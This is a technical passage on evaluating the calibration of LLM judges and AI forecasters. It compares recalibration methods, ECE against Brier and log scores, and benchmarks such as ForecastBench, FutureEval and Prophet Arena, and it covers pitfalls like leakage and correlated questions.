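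| Map | Labels used | Brier score | ECE | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.414 | 0.393 | |
| Platt scaling | 24 from the source | 0.362 | 0.371 | 0.34 |
| Isotonic regression | 24 from the source | 0.336 | 0.349 | 0.33 |
| Temperature scaling | 24 from the source | 0.267 | 0.281 | 0.13 |
| Temperature scaling | seven other domains | 0.251 | 0.271 | 0.17 |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the target | 0.278 | 0.257 | 0.12 |
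| Temperature scaling | 16 from the target | 0.243 | 0.254 | 0.09 |

Afrin and Shihab emphasise the contrast between harm rates of 0.09 for temperature scaling on the target domain and 0.34 for Platt scaling on the source domain. These cases differ in both calibration map and domain. With temperature scaling on both domains, target labels lower the harm rate only from 0.13 to 0.09, and the uncertainty intervals overlap almost completely. With Platt scaling on both, target labels lower it from 0.34 to 0.12.

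Platt scaling transfers badly because the constant it adds can carry the source domain's base rate into the target. In a fifth of the source fits, the multiplier was practically 0, so the map gave every answer the same probability. If 80% of the answers in the source domain are correct, such a map gives every answer 0.80. In a target domain where 30% are correct, its Brier score is 0.46. Temperature scaling can't carry over the base rate this way because it only moves probabilities towards 0.5 or away from it.

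The best map, temperature scaling with target labels, had an average Brier score of 0.243, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always reporting 0.5. Much of its benefit may have come from pulling extreme reports towards 0.5. Results were better for stronger judges. For the four with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling with 16 target labels lowered the Brier score from 0.299 to 0.181, but Platt scaling fitted on source labels did harm in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the score fell from 0.232 to 0.180 with target labels and rose to 0.284 with source labels.

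Afrin and Shihab's test sets are very small. They computed ECE with four bins of six answers each, so even a perfectly calibrated judge with reports near 0.5 would have an average ECE of about 0.16. Averaging over hundreds of transfers doesn't remove this bias. The 448 transfers also overstate the amount of evidence, because a map fitted on the target doesn't depend on the source and each of its results is counted seven times. Its harm rate of 0.09 means that it did harm in six of 64 combinations of judge and domain.

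Still, the advice to collect labels from the target domain rests on Brier scores, not ECE. Temperature scaling with target labels also came first on answers from the second model, with a harm rate of 0.05. It was best or tied for best in all ten ways of splitting the data.

### Why ranking can survive

Suppose a judge uses the reports 0.9 and 0.6 equally often. The table gives the frequency of correct answers in two domains.

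| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at 0.9 | 90% | 40% |
| Correct at 0.6 | 60% | 10% |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.50 |

The judge ranks answers equally well in both domains, because a higher report means a better chance of being correct. But in the second domain, every report is 50 percentage points too high. A manager who checks the lowest-rated answers first would notice no difference there, but one who accepts every answer rated above 0.8 would accept mostly wrong answers.

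Strictly increasing maps such as temperature scaling leave the order of the reports unchanged, so they can't change AUROC. Across the 448 transfers in their main experiment, Afrin and Shihab measured an average AUROC of 0.611 both before and after temperature scaling. A stable AUROC is therefore no evidence that a recalibration map works in the new domain.

For the same reason, recalibration can't repair a bad ranking. Landesberg had five judges pick the best of four responses to each prompt and measured what share of the possible improvement over random choice they achieved. Recalibrating their scores with a non-decreasing map changed this share by only about 0.3 percentage points on average.

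### The accuracy gap between domains

A simple warning sign would be a large accuracy gap, which is Afrin and Shihab's term for the difference between the two domains in the share of correct answers. If a judge is calibrated on average in the source domain, its calibration error in the target domain is at least the accuracy gap minus the change in its average report. In the example, the share of correct answers falls from 75% to 25% while the average report stays at 0.75, so the error is at least 0.50. If the average report had also fallen to 0.25, the bound would be 0, and the accuracy gap would not show whether the judge was miscalibrated in the target domain.

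A gap of 0 doesn't rule out miscalibration either. Suppose a judge reports 0.25 and 0.75 equally often and is calibrated in the source domain. In one target domain, nothing changes. In another, 75% of the answers given 0.25 are correct, and 25% of the answers given 0.75 are correct. Half of the answers are correct in each of the three domains, but the calibration error is 0 in the first target domain and 0.50 in the second.

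In the main experiment, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the change in Brier score after Platt scaling was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. With answers from the second model, it was 0.09. Wrongly using the same labels to measure both the gap and the outcome would have given a correlation of 0.44 in the main experiment. The judge's own Brier score on the 16 target answers predicted more reliably how well the Platt scaling map would do.

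Measuring the gap also requires labels from the target domain. Afrin and Shihab built a formal test that rejects a map only if it can establish that the map's calibration error is above 0.10. In simulations with 1,024 labels per domain, the test detected only 13% of the maps that should have failed, and with 256 or fewer it detected none. With 16 labels, fitting a new temperature is more useful than running the test.

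### The same judges on three sets of votes

Kargi and Salinas fitted a separate $\beta$ for each judge on each of three collections of human votes. Two come from Chatbot Arena, and the third, ComparIA, is in French. They computed ECE with ten equal-mass bins, comparing the confidence in the judge's preferred response with how often the voter agreed.

| Judge | Arena 100K | Arena 140K | ComparIA |
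|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.027 | | 0.101 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.031 | 0.053 | 0.044 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.036 | 0.046 | 0.034 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.040 | 0.051 | |
| Gemma4-E4B | 0.051 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.055 | 0.057 | 0.063 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 0.058 | 0.091 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.102 | 0.040 | 0.080 |

Qwen3-32B has the lowest error on the first collection and the highest on the French one, even after refitting. Other evidence supports this reversal. On ComparIA, Qwen3-32B changed its preferred response in 46.8% of comparisons when the responses swapped places, and the size of its score gap hardly predicted whether it agreed with voters. Its fitted $\beta$ fell from 0.50 to 0.13, so a two-point lead implied a preference probability of 0.56 instead of 0.73.

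With about 10,000 decisive votes, a calibrated judge would have an ECE of about 0.01 by chance. The difference between 0.027 and 0.102 on the first collection is therefore real, but 0.051 and 0.055 are practically tied. A low ECE also doesn't show that a judge is informative, since a small enough $\beta$ brings every probability close to 0.5.

The study's main result concerns model rankings and doesn't rely on ECE. Each model gets an Elo rating, and the difference between two models' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The ratings Kargi and Salinas computed from the judges' plain verdicts differed from human-based ratings by 45.9 points on average. Using the fitted probabilities instead reduced the average difference to 17.9 points.

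But that improvement doesn't show that the probabilities are right for individual comparisons. In another test, giving every winner the same probability of 0.75 produced an average error of 17.5 points, compared with 17.8 for fitted probabilities. Kargi and Salinas point out that they could identify 0.75 as the best constant only after seeing the results. Still, the comparison suggests that most of the gain came from making the verdicts less extreme.

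### ConfidenceBench and the wrong baseline

ConfidenceBench asks models to answer 200 four-option questions, not to judge others' answers. It is still a useful template for evaluating judges because its main measure is a proper score. The table shows seven of its 15 models. The last column gives the Brier score each model would get if it reported its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

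| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.745 | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.708 | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.606 | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.578 | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
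| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Sonnet 4.5 has a lower ECE than Opus 4.5 but a worse Brier score, so ranking them by ECE would favour the model with the less useful probabilities.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues also compare each model with a random guesser that reports 25% and scores 0.1875. Five models do worse, which sounds damning. But a calibrated model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% would score 0.24, so it would also lose to the guesser despite knowing more. Compared with a constant report of their own accuracy, only Flash-Lite does clearly worse. Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash do better, and the other two are about level.

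The baseline misleads because the score covers only the chosen answer. A model could get a perfect score of 0 by choosing wrong answers and giving each a probability of 0. This problem doesn't arise when a judge chooses between two responses, because its probability for one determines its probability for the other. A judge that always reports 0.5 then scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes, which makes it a fair baseline.

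## How should AI forecasters be scored?

An evaluator can get more data on an LLM judge by paying someone to label more answers, but more data on an AI forecaster has to wait until the predicted events are decided. A single election can settle dozens of questions at once. The forecaster's score also depends heavily on which questions are in the test and what it could look up.

### AI systems against the best human forecasters

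The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters by July 2026. A test of equal accuracy gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and p-values between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These tests did not detect a difference in accuracy, but that does not show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally good.

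The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, so the comparison with newer systems is a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that they worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute itself acknowledges that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

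Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, avoids the problem in its FutureEval tournaments by giving bots and professional forecasters the same new questions. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast, does the same for ten leading bots, and compares the two. A negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
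| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. Its two-sided p-value is 0.935, which implies the interval in the table if there were about 100 questions. The bots have clearly improved since 2025, but the summer data are compatible with a lead of several points for either side.

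Individual results still favour people slightly. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine of ten in the spring. Adding weaker bots to the team lowers its score. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

Each ForecastBench round has 250 market questions, which come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and 250 dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics. (In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price of a contract that pays one dollar can serve as an estimate of the event's probability.) The benchmark scores the two types separately and averages the results.

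Forecasters who join at different times answer different questions, so a raw Brier score would favor whoever got the easy ones. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe a difficulty-adjusted Brier score that corrects for this. For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts are due. Suppose one forecaster has a Brier score of 0.06 on questions where the price scored 0.05, and another has 0.18 on questions where the price scored 0.20. Subtracting the price's score from each forecaster's gives +0.01 and −0.02, so the second forecaster comes out ahead despite having the higher raw score.

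For dataset questions, which have no market price, a regression models each score as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect, and estimates both from forecasters whose questions overlap. Bastani and colleagues note that GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, so comparing them depends entirely on other models whose questions link the two. If some questions are hard for people but easy for models, or the reverse, a single difficulty estimate will be wrong for at least one group.

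ForecastBench then adds the average difficulty back and converts the result into the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

$$\text{Brier Index}=\bigl(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\bigr)\times 100\%.$$

Always predicting 50% gives an index of 50%, and perfect foresight gives 100%. The index is a monotonic transformation of the Brier score. Kučinskas and colleagues conclude from this that it is strictly proper, but such transformations don't always preserve propriety. On a single question, the square root turns squared error into absolute error, which is improper. The incentive to misreport nearly vanishes over hundreds of independent questions, and the square root never changes the order of the final scores.

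A bigger drawback is that the index can change even when the forecaster hasn't. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, gives an example from the superforecasters' results on market questions. Their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Adding the average difficulty of 0.0769 gives 0.0596, or an index of 75.6%. Four months earlier, the same forecasts had an index of 80.3%, because the questions that had resolved by then were easier on average. The difference from the market's score, −0.0173, is the better number to quote.

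### How FutureEval compares forecasts

FutureEval uses the log score, and its comparisons are differences between forecasters on the same question. For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is

$$100\times\ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}},$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the team gave to the actual outcome. If the professionals gave it 0.80 and the bots 0.72, the bots score −10.5. An average of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did (as a geometric average). At −0.26, they gave it about 0.3% less.

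A hard question lowers both teams' log scores, so comparing the scores removes much of the effect of difficulty. Metaculus also picks the bot team using questions that the professionals did not answer, so bots can't get onto the team through lucky guesses on the questions used for the comparison.

Neither ForecastBench nor Metaculus ranks forecasters by calibration. The leaderboard in a ForecastBench (2025) presentation lists Brier scores for each question type, with confidence intervals and p-values. Metaculus points out that its probabilistic forecasts make it possible to measure calibration, but it compares bots with professionals by the difference in their scores, which shows which team did better but not whether either team is calibrated.

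Outside researchers can fill this gap. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) computed both ten-bin ECE and the Brier score for 70 LLM forecasters in the ForecastBench data.

### Prophet Arena's three rankings

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports a Brier score, ECE and a market return for each model. Its benchmark, Prophet Arena, uses events from the prediction market Kalshi. An event such as a championship contains several yes-or-no markets, one per team. The results cover 72,136 markets from 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025. Of the 23 models, the table shows the five that the paper highlights.

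| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | 0.943 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | 0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | 0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | 0.883 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | 0.805 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.899 |

Claude Sonnet 4 ranks first of the five models by ECE, second by return and third by Brier score. Grok-4 ranks second by Brier score but fourth by return. The market price has the worst ECE in the table, although only GPT-5 has a better Brier score.

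Some of this disagreement is probably noise. The three lowest ECEs differ by at most 0.002, and the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 4's return extends 0.10 in each direction.

The measures also weight the data differently. Yang and colleagues average the Brier score within each event and then across events, but they pool all markets to compute ECE. An event has 53 markets on average, so events with many markets can dominate the ECE. Suppose half of the events have one market and the other half have 99. A forecaster that is 0.20 too high on the events with one market and calibrated on the rest would have a pooled ECE of about 0.002. Giving each event equal weight would raise it to 0.10. Peng and colleagues likewise weight questions equally for the Brier score and subquestions equally for ECE.

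Resolution is another possible reason, since it affects the Brier score but not ECE. The market may separate likely from unlikely outcomes better than Llama-4-Scout does, even if its prices are further from the observed frequencies.

The market return measures something else again. For each market, the evaluator spends one dollar on "yes" if the model's probability is at least the price, and on "no" otherwise. The return therefore depends on which side of the price the forecast falls, but not on how far away it is. Take an event with a price of 0.10 and a true probability of 0.15:

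| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Bet | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.131 | no | 0.94 |
| 0.11 | 0.129 | yes | 1.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.330 | yes | 1.50 |

The absurd forecast of 0.60 earns as much as the sensible 0.11, and far more than 0.09. Bets on unlikely events also make the return very noisy, because a dollar spent at a price of 0.02 becomes either 50 dollars or nothing. All five models lost money, since their returns were below the break-even value of 1.

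The question set limits how far these rankings generalise. Sports made up 76% of the events, though Yang and colleagues found similar patterns after rebalancing the categories. The models also saw current market prices before they answered.

### A conclave with 100 cardinals

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes how a calibration measure can give the more useful forecast a worse score. For example, two forecasters might each estimate the probability that each of 100 cardinals will be elected pope at a conclave. One gives every cardinal 1%. The other gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95.

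| Measure | 1% for everyone | Front-runners at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, one bin per value | 0 | 0.0098 |
| ECE, ten equal-width bins | 0 | 0.0003 |
| Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |
| Log score | 0.056 | 0.032 |

The forecaster who knows more has the worse ECE and the better proper scores. The forecaster who gives everyone 1% gets a perfect ECE no matter who wins. The better-informed forecaster could not have looked calibrated at 10%, because at most one of the five front-runners can become pope in a single conclave, so the observed frequency is either 0% or 20%. Over many conclaves, its probabilities might still be nearly right, although they add up to only 97.5%.

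With ten equal-width bins, the penalty almost disappears if 10% falls in the lowest bin, because that bin then pools both of the informed forecaster's values. If each bin includes its lower edge instead, 10% moves to the next bin and the penalty returns.

### Rare events and even odds

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* illustrates a different weakness of the Brier score with a test of 100 questions. Half concern events with a 50% base rate, and half concern rare events with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts every rare-event question perfectly but reports 50% on all the even-odds questions. Another reports 5% on every rare-event question but has some skill on the even-odds questions, where its Brier score is 0.15 compared with the first forecaster's 0.25.

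The table assumes that this forecaster is calibrated and always reports about 0.82 or 0.18 on the even-odds questions, because the log score can't be calculated from the Brier score of 0.15 alone.

| | Perfect on rare events | Some skill at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, rare events | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Brier score, even odds | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| **Brier score, all questions** | **0.125** | **0.099** |
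| Log score, rare events | 0 | 0.199 |
| Log score, even odds | 0.693 | 0.477 |
| **Log score, all questions** | **0.347** | **0.338** |

Perfect foresight about rare events loses to modest skill elsewhere, because always reporting 5% already has a Brier score of only 0.0475 on them. There is little left to gain. The log score gives rare events more weight and nearly closes the gap, but it does not reverse the order. (It wouldn't do so for any other calibrated forecaster with a Brier score of 0.15 on the even-odds questions either.)

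The log score's extra weight on rare events also makes it more sensitive to a single bad forecast. If the expert on rare events gave 0.1% to just one event that then happened, its log score would rise by about 0.07, to 0.42, while its Brier score would rise by only 0.01.

ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment would not help here, since it subtracts the same amount from both forecasters' scores when they answer the same questions. Computing a skill score within each group and averaging the two would help. The expert on rare events has a skill of 1 on them and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.5, while the other forecaster has skills of 0 and 0.4, for an average of 0.2. But 50 questions with a 5% base rate contain only two or three events, so the skill score for rare events would be unreliable. Whether rare events deserve equal weight depends on what the forecasts are for, though they probably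 do if the rare events are pandemics.

### What should a forecaster have to beat?

The same 100 questions offer several baselines:

- Reporting 50% every time gives a Brier score of 0.25.
- Reporting the overall base rate of 27.5% gives 0.199.
- Reporting the base rate of each group, 50% or 5%, gives 0.149.

A forecaster with no insight into any individual question can therefore beat the overall base rate by 0.05 by recognising which questions concern rare events. To show knowledge of individual cases, it has to beat the base rate within each category.

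*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (September 2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and compared them with the overall base rate. The models received only the question and could not search for news. On questions that resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards, the base rate's Brier score was about 0.216. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, which is 0.024 to 0.033 better. Qwen2.5-32B did not differ significantly from the base rate, and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B was 0.018 worse than the base rate.

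The Claude models clearly beat a constant forecast, but some of their advantage could come from recognising types of question. The baseline is a single frequency for the whole period, although the questions cover areas as different as weather, cryptocurrency and sport. Some of the advantage could also come from memory, because the study sets its dividing date using the earliest training cut-off among the four Claude models. The other three have cut-offs in July 2025, August 2025 and January 2026, so they may have seen the outcomes of some questions during training.

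Tests on past events have other leaks. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of asking a forecaster in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if the answer is already known in 2025, it must be "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set, and 10% in another, had already been settled in a similar way. Search engines also don't reliably hide pages written after a given date. ForecastBench, FutureEval and Prophet Arena avoid these leaks by asking about events that have not happened yet.

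The market price is a much harder baseline to beat than any base rate, but a model can easily copy it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. It submitted the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions, and at the time it led the models on market questions, ahead of several newer ones.

Dominus calculated how much copying the market price improves a forecaster's score. On market questions, ForecastBench's own test models had a median Brier Index of 51.5% without the price and 68.1% with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have given about 70.9%. Of 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. The closest were Cassi AI's system, which beat the market's Brier score by 0.022, and the superforecasters,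 who beat it by 0.017, and both differences would be significant if tested alone.

A well-informed forecaster should often agree with the market, so a forecast close to the price does not prove copying. The superforecasters also saw the prices. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* proposes giving every forecaster the price and measuring how much each one improves on it. The adjusted score for market questions already measures this improvement because it subtracts the market's error, so a forecaster that copied the current price would score exactly 0.

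### When questions share an outcome

Suppose two candidates are equally likely to win an election, and 100 events each have a 90% chance of happening if the first candidate wins and a 10% chance if the second does. An honest forecaster reports 50% for every event and has a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster that gambles on the first candidate winning reports 90% for every event. Its Brier score is 0.09 if that candidate wins and 0.73 if not, an average of 0.41.

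The Brier score is still proper, since gambling makes the expected score much worse. But if two forecasters gamble on opposite candidates, one of them is certain to beat the honest forecaster and top the leaderboard. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that the top scorer among many LLMs may have won through this kind of overconfidence. It also quotes the winner of a human contest who chose answers to maximise the chance of finishing first.

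Shared outcomes also make a test less informative than its size suggests. If questions come in groups of $m$, and the scores within a group have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ questions carry about as much information about the average score as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 1,000 questions in groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 95. ECE suffers in the same way. If the outcomes within each group have that correlation and the reports are all near 50%, a calibrated forecaster whose groups stay together in ten equal-mass bins would have an ECE of about 0.13 by chance, compared with 0.04 for 1,000 independent questions.

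Comparing two forecasters question by question removes some of the noise, because a surprising outcome usually worsens both scores. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, the squared errors of different models had an average correlation of 0.62 on the later questions. For two models with equally variable scores, this makes the standard error of their difference 38% smaller than if the errors were independent, which is like having 2.6 times as many questions. Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 had Brier scores of 0.183 and 0.192, with widely overlapping intervals, but Opus 4.6 was significantly worse in the paired comparison.

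Pairing does not solve the problem of related questions. If one forecaster leans towards a candidate on 20 questions, the election result moves all 20 score differences together. The evaluator can allow for this by resampling whole groups:

1. Put questions that depend on the same event into one group.
2. For each question, subtract one forecaster's score from the other's.
3. Draw groups at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. Keep every question in each group drawn.
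4. Average the differences, and repeat the procedure several thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages is the confidence interval.

If the score differences within each group of 20 in the example have a correlation of 0.5, this interval is about 3.2 times as wide as one from resampling individual questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* resamples individual questions. That may matter little for its sample of 3,000 from more than 600,000 markets, but it would matter a lot for Prophet Arena, whose 72,136 markets belong to only 1,367 events.

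Deciding which questions to group together takes judgment. Two questions about the same football match clearly belong together, but a war or a pandemic can affect nearly every question in a season, and then even resampling by group gives too narrow an interval. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* therefore recommends testing forecasters in several separate periods, each with a new forecast date, so that the outcome of any one election is unknown in only one period. The professionals finished ahead in all six FutureEval seasons in the table, which come close to this design, although the bots changed between seasons.
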